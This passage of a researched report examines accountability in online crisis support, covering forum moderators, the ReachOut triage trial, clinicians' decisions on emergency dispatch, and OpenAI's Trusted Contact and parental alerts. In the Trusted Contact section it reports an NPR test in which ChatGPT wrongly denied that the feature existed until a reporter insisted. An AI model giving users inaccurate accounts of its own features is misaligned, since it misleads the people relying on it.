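Robinson and colleagues studied moderators through a realist synthesis, a review of what works in which circumstances and why. They combined nine published papers, five training manuals and interviews with 13 moderators and five senior staff at British forums. Moderators coped better when their organisation was clear about where their responsibility for users ended. They also needed regular supervision, colleagues to share decisions with and up-to-date instructions for responding to risk. Some had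 a second role, such as treating patients in person, and could give moderation lower priority when the two conflicted.

An organisation provides all of these. A moderator can ask for supervision or a better protocol, but can't create either alone in the middle of a shift. Robinson and colleagues based their recommendations on people's accounts of the work and have not yet tested whether the recommendations improve moderators' wellbeing or users' safety.

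### When there is no flag

Moderators can learn of a crisis from members as well as from software. In the threads that Perry and Christensen studied, another member usually noticed the danger first. The forum assigned its experienced members to alert staff, which they did by tagging a moderator in their reply. In Rowan's case, described in the first section, two members replied kindly but neither reported the post. That could easily happen on a forum with no experienced members online.

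*Design Guidelines for Online Health Forums* mentions systems that highlight posts left unanswered for a set period. This kind of flag doesn't depend on a post's wording, so it can catch a post that a classifier has misread, provided nobody has replied to it.

Some services have moderators read everything. One moderator interviewed by Perry and colleagues described checking every post on a busy forum by herself, including many that carried no risk, when she would rather have focused on the ones that did. Reading everything avoids relying on a threshold, but the moderator must then do the sorting that software does elsewhere, which leaves less time for replies.

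A moderator's presence may change what people write. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) compared an unmoderated chat app with the moderated app that replaced it. Users wrote about twice as many messages per conversation when a moderator was there, and they expressed negative feelings more openly. However, the two apps ran at different times, and the moderated one had only 317 conversations, against 7,079 on the unmoderated one. If the effect is real, a moderator also makes risk easier to see by encouraging people to talk about it.

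### The ReachOut triage trial

Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019) ran the fullest test of how flags affect moderators' behaviour. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* used data from July 2012 to October 2017 from the ReachOut forum for Australians aged 14 to 25. Its classifier predates today's language models, but few researchers have measured what moderators do after software flags a post.

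The software gave every new message one of four labels:

- **Green**: moderators can leave the message to the community.
- **Amber**: the message matters but is not urgent. A moderator should wait and reply if no member does.
- **Red**: a moderator should reply as soon as possible, probably because the writer is in distress or the message could upset others.
- **Crisis**: the writer or someone they know is at risk of harm. A moderator should reply as soon as possible and follow the escalation procedure if appropriate.

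A sidebar on the forum listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered. The researchers trained the classifier on 947 messages and tested it on another 280. Three people had independently labelled all of these messages, with reasonable agreement (a kappa of 0.706, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The classifier's F1 was 0.84 for separating green messages from the rest, but only 0.60 for separating red and crisis messages from green and amber ones. It was therefore fairly good at choosing messages for the sidebar but less good at putting the most urgent ones at the top.

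Milne and colleagues compared three periods. The first covered the four years before the software launched. The researchers labelled messages from this period afterwards, so the labels could not have influenced anyone. In the second, which lasted 114 days from August 2016, moderators had the software but no guidance on using it. The third began in November 2016 with a training session for all moderators and lasted 323 days.

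| Label | Share answered: before | Software only | Software and training | Median reply time: before | Software only | Software and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 33.6% | 21.6% | 44.1% | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min |
| Amber | 65.2% | 59.7% | 60.2% as published; 76.5% from the counts | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min |
| Red | 75.8% | 65.5% | 80.1% | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min |
| Crisis | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min |

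The amber row appears to contain an error. Milne and colleagues report that the share of amber messages with a reply fell from 65.2 to 60.2 percent, and they attribute the fall to the training, in which moderators learned to answer amber messages only if the community had overlooked them. But the same table lists 5,322 replies to 6,955 messages after the training, which is 76.5 percent. The count of 5,322 matches the number of messages in their analysis of reply times, and in their regression amber messages were also more likely to get a reply after the training. The share answered therefore probably rose by about 11 points.

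Before moderators had any software, they answered four in five crisis messages. Once they had it, that share rose by one percentage point, the median reply time fell by 80 percent, and very long waits became less common.

The software may not explain the whole improvement in speed, because a group of new volunteers joined at the time of the training. Having more people on shift makes replies faster even if nobody looks at the sidebar. The researchers therefore used regression to estimate how much difference the software and training made among messages posted when similar numbers of moderators and members were active.

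In the regression, neither the software nor the training contributed significantly to the share of crisis messages answered. The strongest predictor was the number of moderators active when the message appeared. The paper's abstract and results section conflict on reply times. According to the abstract, triage made no significant contribution for crisis messages once activity was taken into account. But in the results section, the trial period made a significant difference (P = .001, against a cut-off of .004), though the number of active moderators again had a larger effect.

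The raw fall and the regression are compatible, because the fall is the whole change users experienced and the regression is meant to estimate how much of it was due to the software. Some of the improvement probably came from the software, since 96 of the 114 minutes by which the median fell had gone before the new volunteers arrived. However, that earlier drop is based on only 30 answered crisis messages, and the direct comparison between the first two periods narrowly missed the researchers' cut-off for statistical significance.

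The regression may miss part of the sidebar's effect. If the sidebar made moderating more engaging and so brought moderators online more often, any resulting benefit would be attributed to their presence and not to the software. Milne and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the analysis may exaggerate the effect of moderator numbers, because a message can only get a reply if a moderator is active.

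The before-and-after comparison included no second forum without the software, so we don't know how far unmeasured changes would have reduced reply times anyway. The first period was also so long that its median may not describe the forum in the months just before the launch. The forum was growing too, from about 43 member messages a day in the first period to 97 in the third, based on the paper's counts, while messages labelled crisis rose from one every four days to about one a day. Answering the same share of nearly four times as many crisis messages was an achievement, but we can't tell from the trial whether it was due to the software or the new volunteers.

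The figures also don't show what happened to people in danger. The software assigned every label, so a desperate message that it wrongly marked green counts as green in the results. The median leaves out messages that never got a reply, including 59 of the 320 labelled crisis in the last period. Trainees may have answered some of those 59, because the researchers excluded trainees' replies. The researchers also didn't measure whether faster replies helped anyone.

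The most useful result for the question of accountability is that how quickly people in crisis got a reply depended more on how many moderators were active than on the triage system. Managers can do far more about staffing than any one moderator can, though a moderator can still be asked why a red message sat in the sidebar for an hour while they were answering green ones.

### Later deployments

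Cerebral's response times of more than nine hours and, later, about ten minutes measure different things. The nine-hour figure, which Swaminathan and colleagues took from an internal analysis, is an average for chat messages in general, and a few messages left over a weekend can raise an average a great deal. The ten-minute figure is a median and covers only messages that the software flagged. It measures the time until a specialist has assessed the message, which may be before anyone has contacted the patient.

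The software accounted for nearly all of those ten minutes. It typically took 8 to 11 minutes to post an alert, and a specialist then dealt with it in a minute or less. Cerebral had a dedicated crisis team watching the channel, so a forum with one moderator and a backlog is unlikely to get the same result from the same software.

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* measured how long it took to send crisis resources to high-risk users in a service where software and moderators both looked for suicidal thoughts. It took 245 seconds on average, counted from when a moderator asked the last question needed to identify the person as high-risk. Moderators often used this time to check their judgment and keep the person talking. The standard deviation was 557 seconds, so some people must have waited much longer than the average. The measurement leaves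 out the time before the last question, when a person is most likely to go unnoticed. The researchers did not examine how these users felt after the referral.

Software has also started to help with replies. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) describes an AI assistant on a WhatsApp crisis line in India, where more than 200 counsellors used it in over 200,000 conversations. The counsellors kept control of every message they sent. They reported less mental strain and greater efficiency, but worried about relying on the assistant too much and losing their skills. An assistant like this makes it harder to tell whose judgment a reply reflects, even though the counsellor sends it.

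### Do flags make moderators careless or tired?

The fear that flags will make people less careful comes largely from other fields. In aviation, automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much, including by overlooking problems it fails to report. In hospitals, alarm fatigue means that staff respond slowly or not at all because monitors sound so often without good reason. Both are reasons to look for similar problems in crisis services, but moderators work differently from pilots and nurses. A moderator who opens a flag can read the words the software scored and disagree with the score at once, whereas an unflagged post has nothing to prompt a check. Over-reliance on flags therefore seems more likely to make moderators neglect unflagged posts than accept false alarms without question.

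The ReachOut trial offers some indirect evidence on whether moderators neglect messages outside the sidebar. When the software arrived without training, the share of green messages that moderators answered fell from 33.6 to 21.6 percent. The share of red messages answered fell by ten percentage points in the same months, even though red messages appeared in the sidebar. Unfamiliar software and a sudden increase in traffic would therefore explain both falls better than neglect would. After the training, moderators answered 44.1 percent of green messages, more than before the software arrived.

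So the ReachOut moderators did not neglect unflagged messages in general. But the trial did not count the few green messages that should have been red or crisis, which matter most. Milne and colleagues recognised that moderators might rely on the sidebar and miss urgent posts elsewhere. They set the classifier to favour catching urgent messages over avoiding false alarms, and they gave ordinary members a way to add a post to the sidebar. These precautions were sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether they worked.

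The published figures show little sign of alarm fatigue. By the last period of the ReachOut trial, the software was flagging 30 percent of members' messages, or about 29 a day. The share of red messages answered rose, and the share of crisis messages held steady. At Cerebral, about two thirds of flags were correct. The reported accuracy implies about 25 flags a day, including eight or nine false alarms, but specialists kept responding within about a minute.

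False alarms put little strain on staff at either service. ReachOut had new volunteers to share the work, and Cerebral's figures cover only one month. The two services therefore offer little guidance for one like the hypothetical service in the previous section, where the looser threshold produced more than five false alarms for every real case. Response speed is also an imperfect measure of attention, since a tired moderator can close a flag in seconds without reading the post properly.

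Distressing posts wear moderators down. Robinson and colleagues found that repeated exposure can desensitise them, and moderators at The Mix described worrying about users for days. Unlike alarm fatigue, this strain comes from real cases rather than false alarms, so a more accurate detector would not help and might make it worse by filling the queue with only serious cases. Shorter shifts, breaks and supervision are more promising remedies.

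A service could test whether its moderators rely too much on flags. It could build practice shifts from old, anonymised posts of known severity, remove the flags from some of the serious ones and count how many the moderators still find. Repeating the exercise at the end of a long shift would show whether tiredness makes a difference. If moderators missed many of the serious unflagged posts, managers would know that often nobody looks closely at posts the software scores low.

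## The clinician: deciding when to hand over or call emergency services

A moderator who can't settle a case refers it to a clinician. The clinician can keep working with the person online, hand the case to a local service or call the emergency services, and often has to choose without knowing the person's name or address. Her decision depends partly on her own judgment and partly on arrangements her service has already made.

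### Togetherall's procedure

*Promoting a safer digital experience in mental health services* (Appleton, 2021) describes the procedure at Togetherall, the commercial peer forum, in some detail. Togetherall commissioned the discussion paper, and Appleton's co-author, Gregor Henderson, also gives the company strategic advice. The paper is therefore a good source for what the procedure was in 2021 but a weak one for how well it worked.

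At that time, at least one or two Togetherall members were in crisis on an average day. Staff learned of them through keyword searches, AI analysis, reports from other members or a high-risk result on a depression questionnaire. The moderators, called Wall Guides, replied first, on the forum and by private message. If they found a risk, they consulted the Duty Team, a group of service managers, senior clinicians and a consultant psychiatrist. A named member of this team was responsible at all hours.

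The procedure has eight steps:

1. Identify the risk.
2. Make contact with the member and keep it, when possible.
3. Try to de-escalate online.
4. If that fails or isn't appropriate, seek outside help that fits the risk.
5. Keep monitoring the member until the handover.
6. Make a "warm" handover to the outside agency.
7. Follow up with the agency and, where possible, the member.
8. Review the case, the risk and the outcome.

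Togetherall prefers members to get help themselves, for instance by seeing a doctor. If a member needs more support than that, a duty clinician manages the handover to a local mental health or student service. If there is an immediate threat to life, staff use a "red button" response and contact the emergency services directly.

Each commissioner signs a Risk Management Agreement, which lists its local procedures, contacts and the support available in its area. The Duty Team can look up the agreement during a case, and software copies the local details into template messages for the Wall Guides. In Rowan's case, the clinician could have used an agreement like this to find out whom to ring at the university at half past midnight. The commissioner is also accountable for the details it lists, so if the university had given a night-time number that nobody answered, it would have to explain why.

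Appleton found no clear legal requirement for digital mental health providers to have an escalation process. It was also unclear whether the provider, the commissioner or both would be liable if a provider responded badly and a user came to harm. The agreements may not settle this, since Appleton describes them as covering procedures and contacts and doesn't list liability among their contents. He also concluded that the sector needed common standards. That may well be right, although common standards would also suit a company that already had a procedure.

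Togetherall has since put more emphasis on its clinicians' qualifications. *Choosing the Right Digital Mental Health Partner*, an undated post by Locke, the company's chief clinical officer, accompanies a claim that more than 50 licensed clinicians oversee the forum around the clock. Locke argues that only a licensed clinician, not AI or a volunteer, can decide whether to call for a welfare check, in which police or other responders visit someone to see if they are safe. He offers no comparison to support this, and he doesn't mention the Duty Team or the agreements, so the post isn't evidence that the 2021 procedure still applies. But he does advise commissioners to ask any provider for written examples of how it has handled escalations, and these could be more informative than a job title.

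### Who decides on emergency dispatch

At Crisis Text Line, volunteers talk to texters, but only the clinical supervisors who oversee the conversations can start what the charity calls an active rescue. A supervisor has to believe that the texter will go through with a plan to end their life and can't be kept safe any other way. The supervisor then gives the texter's phone number and carrier to a local 911 centre.

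Shout, a British text service that the charity Mental Health Innovations runs partly on Crisis Text Line's technology, divides the decision in much the same way. Under Shout's privacy notice (2026), volunteers try to make a safety plan with a texter whose life is at imminent risk. If they can't, a clinician may pass the texter's details to the emergency services. Volunteers can't see phone numbers, so they couldn't give the police one themselves.

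Shout uses several names for whoever makes this decision. The privacy notice refers to a clinician, a blog post by Shout (2025) refers to the safeguarding team, and Mental Health Innovations' *World suicide prevention offering hope in time of crisis* refers to clinical supervisors. These may all be the same people, but a texter who wanted to complain about a police visit would struggle to work out who had made the decision.

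The 988 Lifeline leaves more to the counsellor. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires each centre to have a supervisor whom counsellors can reach at all hours, but each centre decides when they must contact the supervisor. Ideally, counsellors get approval before requesting dispatch, but the policy doesn't require it. The supervisor doesn't have to be a clinician. Under the supplemental guide, anyone who regularly manages or trains staff and knows the centre's current policies can qualify, but an ordinary colleague can't. At Mental Health Minnesota, a member centre, the counsellor judges imminent risk in consultation with a supervisor, "if available", under the centre's *988 policies and procedures*.

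Both arrangements have advantages. The counsellor has been in the conversation and may sense things that a transcript doesn't convey. A supervisor sees far more cases and hasn't spent an hour becoming frightened for one person. When both are involved, the counsellor can answer for what they asked and passed on, and the supervisor can answer for the dispatch. However, the 988 policy doesn't require the later review of a dispatch to include anyone who wasn't involved in it, so a supervisor could approve a police visit and then review that decision themselves.

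| Service | Who talks to the person | Who decides on dispatch | Test for imminent risk | Published dispatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Volunteer | Clinical supervisor | Suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means and an imminent timeframe | About 0.4% of conversations in 2020, 0.9% in 2023 |
| Shout | Volunteer | Clinician | Life "at imminent risk", which the privacy notice does not define | About 1.3% of conversations |
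| 988 Lifeline | Counsellor | Counsellor, ideally with a supervisor's approval | Likely to cause themselves serious harm in the very near future without action; may rest on stated desire and intent to die, plus capability | 1.7% to 2.0% of calls |

### What the dispatch rates show

Crisis Text Line (2020) reported that under 1 percent of its conversations reached imminent risk and that 40 percent of those ended in an active rescue, or about 28 a day. In the charity's 2023 report, described in the first section, the share of conversations at imminent risk had at least tripled, to 3 percent, and the share that ended with emergency services had roughly doubled. Texters may have been in greater danger, or the charity may have changed what it counted, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

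Shout reports nearly 33,000 emergency interventions in 2.5 million conversations (about 1.3 percent). The rate was similar in one part of England, where Mental Health Innovations' *Shout Sussex Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* reports 121 interventions in almost 8,400 conversations (about 1.4 percent). It was slightly lower at an Irish text service for young people, where spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026) reports 2,922 interventions in five years (about 1.2 percent of conversations).

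The 988 figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), the Vibrant Emotional Health white paper mentioned in the first section. They cover phone calls, so they may not hold for chats and texts. One group of centres, which Vibrant initially paid extra to report on imminent risk, sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and 2023. The national back-up centres sent them on 19,457 of 1,155,584 calls over roughly the same period.

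These totals combine visits that callers agreed to with visits they didn't. According to the 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, callers consent to over half of dispatches. Drapeau's figures only partly support this. At the first group of centres, callers had agreed to 43 percent of dispatches and had not agreed to 42 percent. In the remaining 14 percent, responders couldn't find the person, and the centres didn't record whether there had been consent. The share with consent is just over half only if those cases are excluded. At the back-up centres, callers had agreed to 52 percent of all dispatches.

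Differences between centres are more troubling than the averages. In a sample of calls from 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5 percent of its calls and another on 8.5 percent. The centres may have had different callers, different ideas of imminent risk, or both. The sample is small and predates the current policy, but Drapeau still considers the definition of imminent risk too imprecise, because different counsellors may assess the same situation differently. A caller's chance of a police visit may therefore depend partly on which counsellor answers.

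### The limits of prediction

Clearer wording could make counsellors' decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research into what predicts suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. Known risk factors, such as depression or an earlier attempt, predicted each outcome only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

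A duty clinician may still do better than guessing. The average study in the meta-analysis followed people for nearly ten years, and most tested one risk factor at a time, whereas a clinician has to judge the next few hours and has a conversation to go on. But there is little evidence that people can judge such short-term risk well. Drapeau found no research on whether the 988 Lifeline's three criteria (desire, intent and capability) improve predictions of short-term risk. He also cites the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who argued that suicide risk changes from minute to minute and that any prediction of imminent suicide is therefore "illusory".

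The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, drew on research of this kind in its 2022 guideline on self-harm. The guideline tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide. Staff should instead find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

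Crisis services can follow much of this advice. A clinician who asks someone about a plan, and then works out with them how to get through the night, is assessing need. But she still has to decide whether to call an ambulance, even if she declines to give a score. How much she has to predict depends on the case. If the person has already acted, she needs to recognise an emergency under way, whereas if they have a plan and say they intend to carry it out, she has to predict whether they will.

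### What the clinician can answer for

Suppose a clinician handles 100 cases and correctly judges that each person has a 3 percent chance of making an attempt that night. She decides against sending the police in every case. About three of the 100 will make an attempt, even though she made no mistake. An inquiry that looked only at those three would find people she left without help, but this wouldn't show that her decisions were wrong, just as police finding someone unharmed wouldn't show that she had overreacted by sending them.

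A fair inquiry would therefore examine what the clinician did with the information she had: whether she asked directly about suicide, read the person's earlier messages, tried to agree a plan, consulted a colleague, and checked again when she said she would. In Rowan's case, the clinician planned to reconsider by 1.15. If she had forgotten and Rowan had stayed silent, she would have been accountable for forgetting, even if Rowan had turned out to be safe.

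The 988 Lifeline's form for reviewing dispatches covers whether the counsellor built a rapport, completed a thorough safety assessment, tried to get consent and exhausted the alternatives. It also covers whether they checked for a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone sets out the treatment they would want in a crisis. With a few changes of wording, the form could also be used to review a decision not to send anyone.

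Outcomes matter in judging a clinician's work. One death can't show that she assesses people badly, but if her cases regularly turn out worse than similar cases her colleagues handle, someone should find out why. A service can only make this comparison if it learns what happened to people afterwards. It should also consider how many cases she was handling at once, since a hurried assessment may be the fault of whoever planned the shift.

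### Dispatch without consent

The 988 Lifeline makes two main arguments for sending help to someone who has refused it. The first is that its purpose is to prevent suicide. The second is that people who are thinking of killing themselves are typically ambivalent about dying, and Vibrant Emotional Health cites research indicating this in a 2022 statement on why counsellors may involve the police. On this view, someone who refuses help may feel differently a few hours later. Vibrant concedes in the same statement that a police response is of "questionable efficacy" in preventing suicide.

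Without a firm rule, counsellors may not send help even when a suicide attempt is in progress. Drapeau describes a study by Mishara and colleagues (2007), who listened in on calls to an earlier American network. A suicide attempt was in progress in 33 of the calls, and counsellors sent emergency services in only six of them. Eight callers changed their minds about the attempt, while in ten cases the counsellor did not try to send help. These findings led the Lifeline to write its guidelines on imminent risk.

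Practice seems to have changed by 2012, when Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 491 calls that counsellors had judged to involve imminent risk (*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, 2016). Emergency services were on their way in 77 percent of the cases with an attempt in progress. The two studies used different centres and methods, and Gould and colleagues relied on the counsellors' own reports, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference. Counsellors involved callers in keeping themselves safe on 76.4 percent of all 491 calls and sent help without the caller's cooperation on 24.6 percent.

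Neither set of figures shows how many lives dispatch saves, and nor does the best-known British estimate. Mental Health Innovations announced that Shout had prevented 126 suicides in its first three years, a figure it calculated by assuming that 1 percent of its emergency interventions had saved a life. The charity presents 1 percent as a cautious assumption, but the true share could be higher or lower. If it is right, the intervention made no difference to survival in 99 cases out of 100. Whether saving one life justifies 99 unnecessary visits depends on what those visits do to people.

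The 988 Lifeline acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people, and Locke warns that a needless welfare check can cause distress or harm. But the dispatch figures from all three services record only requests for help. They don't show how many people were grateful, were hospitalised against their will, or were arrested or injured by police. Without those numbers, we can't tell how often a visit leaves someone worse off.

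Loss of trust is another harm, and it extends to people who never make contact. In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41 percent were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40 percent feared a forced hospital visit, and 23 percent feared jail (the groups overlap). The first two figures are about double the one in five that CBS News took from a Pew survey, perhaps because the two sources count different degrees of worry. The poll doesn't show how many people stayed away as a result. If even a small fraction did, they could easily outnumber the people whom police visit against their will, and some of those who stayed away may have been in serious danger.

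Opponents of forced intervention also object to it on principle, apart from these harms. Trans Lifeline's *Unveiling the Risks of 988 with PsychForce Report TV* describes a hotline that involves police or emergency services only with the caller's explicit consent. The Nightline Association, which supports student listening services in Britain, includes a consent-only option in its model policy, citing respect for the caller's wishes and for confidentiality. People who hold this view can accept that some callers whom an ambulance might have saved will die. Better evidence on outcomes wouldn't necessarily change their minds, just as it wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks a service must always try to prevent a death.

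Critics also doubt that softer rules mean fewer forced visits. When the 988 Lifeline revised its policy in December 2022, it dropped the term "active rescue" and stressed collaboration. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that in practice the new policy was "not that different". It can also be unclear whether a caller really consented. The Lifeline counts a dispatch as voluntary only if the person asked for it or agreed without coercion. But a caller who expects the police to come anyway may agree just to have some control over the visit, and the counsellor decides how to record the call.

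The evidence for sending emergency services is strongest when someone has already acted and can't get help alone. The clinician then has little to predict, and delay may be fatal. The evidence is much weaker when the person has only stated an intention, because predictions of whether they will act are unreliable and nobody has measured what the visit achieves. A service that sends police in those cases should at least tell users beforehand, in plain words, what might lead it to do so. Appleton suggests that users should accept an agreement at registration that sets out the limits of confidentiality.

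### When nobody knows where the person is

A clinician who decides to send emergency services may be unable to arrange it if the person's location is unknown. Togetherall's staff can involve the emergency services if the member has given a location or if staff have a verified location, a mobile number or an IP address. An IP address might lead police only to a university campus. Crisis Text Line can't locate texters itself and depends on the 911 centre to do so.

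In the 988 figures, responders couldn't find the person in about one dispatch in seven at the centres in Drapeau's first group, and in about one in ten at the back-up centres. These were phone calls, so there was usually a number to trace, and a forum that holds only an email address would probably do worse.

Some services build this limit into their rules. Under the *Helpline confidentiality policy* of CALM, a British suicide prevention charity, staff break confidentiality without consent when someone is acting on a suicide plan, but only if that person has already disclosed what the emergency services need to find them. This gives callers some control, because anyone who doesn't want a visit can withhold their address. However, two people in equal danger may get different responses because one of them mentioned a street name.

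If the clinician waits to ask for an address until she is sure she needs it, the person may have stopped replying, but if she asks early, the person may guess why and leave. The safest course is probably to ask openly and explain what she would use it for, although a few people will end the conversation when she does. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids the problem by having users name someone in advance.

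A friend who contacts the service may know the address, but then the person at risk isn't there to give consent. Between April and September 2021, 163 centres in the 988 network reported 1,316 involuntary dispatches and 744 voluntary ones after calls from third parties. Across all calls, Drapeau found that voluntary dispatches were consistently more common. The 988 Lifeline recommends that counsellors bring the person at risk into a three-way conversation where they can. A forum could similarly write privately to a member whom others have reported, as Rowan's moderator did, before anyone considers calling the police.

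### After the handover

Once the clinician has found someone to take the case, she has to make sure that they do. A warm handover, the sixth step in Togetherall's procedure, usually means that she speaks to the receiving service herself instead of just giving the person a phone number. Until the handover, Togetherall remains responsible for monitoring the person under the fifth step. In Rowan's case, that would have covered the hours between when she made a plan with the clinician and when the university's counselling service opened at nine.

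None of the eight steps specifies when the receiving service becomes responsible. If the clinician leaves a voicemail at 1.30 and nobody plays it until noon, each service could believe that the other has the case. A rule that the case stays with the clinician until a named person at the other service confirms that they have taken it would prevent this. SAMHSA's *988 & 911* (2025), a toolkit from the American agency that funds 988, recommends that crisis centres and emergency services put their responsibilities in writing, including when to transfer a call and how to share liability.

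The 988 Lifeline requires its centres to check that help arrived after every emergency dispatch. They must do the same when they send a mobile crisis team without consent or to someone still at imminent risk. A counsellor can stay on the line until responders arrive, call the 911 centre or the hospital, or contact the person directly. If nobody reached the person, the 988 Lifeline's guide suggests trying a relative or a treating professional, or asking for further safety checks. Emergency services sometimes refuse to confirm that help arrived, and the centre must then record its attempts to find out.

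This check can confirm that responders reached the person, but usually not whether they helped or whether the person would contact the service again. The clinician could find out both by texting the person a few days later, if the person still wants to hear from the service that sent the police. Togetherall includes the member in its follow-up "where possible". Otherwise, reviewers have to rely on what the agencies are willing to share, and the clinician may never learn whether she made the right decision.

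## The company: review teams, managers and disputed cases

Rowan's clinician made the hardest decision of the night, but her managers had already decided how many people worked with her, whom she could ring and when she could call the police. Managers at AI companies make the same decisions for far more people. ChatGPT has no moderator who knows its users and no duty clinician who phones them. When its software flags a serious case, a review team reads the conversation and decides what to do next.

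### What managers settle beforehand

Managers set both the score at which the software flags a conversation and the written test that reviewers apply after reading it, such as OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Lowering the score adds much more work than loosening the test, because it gives reviewers more conversations to read, while loosening the test changes what happens to those they have already read.

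Managers also decide how many reviewers to employ. Whether OpenAI's small Trusted Contact team can meet its one-hour target depends on how many users have named a contact, which OpenAI has not published. ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people a week. If 1 percent of them had named a contact and each case took ten minutes to review, the team would need 2,000 hours a week, or about 57 people working 35 hours each. If 10 percent had named one, it would need about 570 people. The real workload could be much smaller, because not every such conversation will reach a reviewer. But if the feature became popular, managers would have to hire more people, accept slower reviews or raise the software's threshold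 for flagging conversations.

The reviewers' training is harder to assess because OpenAI calls the Trusted Contact reviewers specially trained but doesn't specify their qualifications in its announcement. Clinicians advised on the feature's design. For threats of violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says reviewers are trained in the company's policies and protocols, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Someone who knows the policies well can judge whether a conversation breaks them, but predicting what the user will do next takes a different skill, and there is little evidence that even clinicians can do it reliably.

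The list of permitted actions may matter more than any of this. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. The April 2026 policy likewise provides for police referrals only when other people are at risk. Under these rules, a reviewer could be certain that an adult was about to attempt suicide and have nobody to tell, unless the user had named a contact. It would be unfair to blame the reviewer for that. The managers who wrote the rules would have to defend them, and they could cite the harm that unwanted police visits do.

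### Trusted Contact, step by step

Suppose Rowan had written her message to ChatGPT instead of the forum. Under the process that OpenAI announced in May 2026, what happened next would have depended on whether she had already named one adult in her settings, say her sister Dana. Dana would have received an invitation explaining the role, and the feature would have stayed off unless she accepted within a week.

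With Dana listed as Rowan's contact, the software detects at 11.10 that Rowan may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT tells Rowan that OpenAI may notify Dana, encourages her to contact Dana first and suggests ways to start the conversation. If Rowan does so, that is probably better than an alert. But she may also stop typing, or remove Dana in her settings, as users can at any time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover what happens to a review already under way if she removes Dana.

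A reviewer then reads the case. If the reviewer agrees that the concern may be serious, Dana gets an email, a text message or a notification in the app, by about 12.10 if the team meets its target. The message, as Engadget quotes it, is mild. It says that Rowan may be going through a difficult time and that Dana should check in with her. Dana can open further details, where she learns that the conversation was about suicide, and follow a link to expert guidance on how to talk about it. She doesn't get a transcript, so she doesn't learn that Rowan mentioned Friday.

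Withholding the transcript protects Rowan's privacy and probably makes people more willing to name someone. But Dana then has to judge the danger without the words that worried the reviewer, though she knows Rowan and may know where Rowan is.

OpenAI describes no further step after the alert, so if Dana is asleep with her phone switched off, nobody there has the job of finding out. By contrast, Togetherall's staff keep monitoring a member until the handover, and the 988 Lifeline's centres have to check that help arrived.

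### Who has a contact

In September 2026, NPR looked into how users learn about Trusted Contact. Its reporter used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about the feature, nor had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague then opened a new account and talked to ChatGPT by voice. When she asked about the feature directly, ChatGPT replied that it could see no such general feature and suggested she was thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

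OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations, which might explain part of the confusion. Its spokesperson added that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when someone who is typing shows signs of suicidal distress. That is late to set it up, because OpenAI can't send an alert until the contact accepts the invitation, and a friend invited at midnight may be asleep or not checking messages.

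If a user has named nobody to contact, ChatGPT can still respond supportively, suggest calling a friend and give the number for 988, but nobody else is alerted.

The experts NPR consulted saw some value in the feature. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people from peer support groups for suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. People who already attend a support group are probably more willing than most to involve a friend, but their answers suggest that some users would sign up if somebody told them about the feature.

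OpenAI could tell them by adding one screen to sign-up. But a question about suicide could put off new users or lead them to pick a contact carelessly. The company told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number, and no one has published evidence on whether the alerts help.

### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier feature for teenagers. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, an Italian news report, says reviewers also alert parents to behaviour that might point to an eating disorder. The alerts also cover violations of ChatGPT's rules on violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

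In practice the alerts seem unreliable. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents too late or not at all when teenagers' accounts were used to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*, a Romanian article that draws on Reuters, relays this finding without figures. The software may have missed the conversations, or reviewers may have dismissed them or taken too long. OpenAI can find out which happened by checking its records, which parents can't see.

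With Trusted Contact, an adult chooses someone they trust to be alerted, but a parental alert goes to whichever parent linked the teenager's account, even if that parent is part of the problem. If no parent has linked the account, there is no one to alert, as with an adult who has no contact.

### Meta and other chatbot developers

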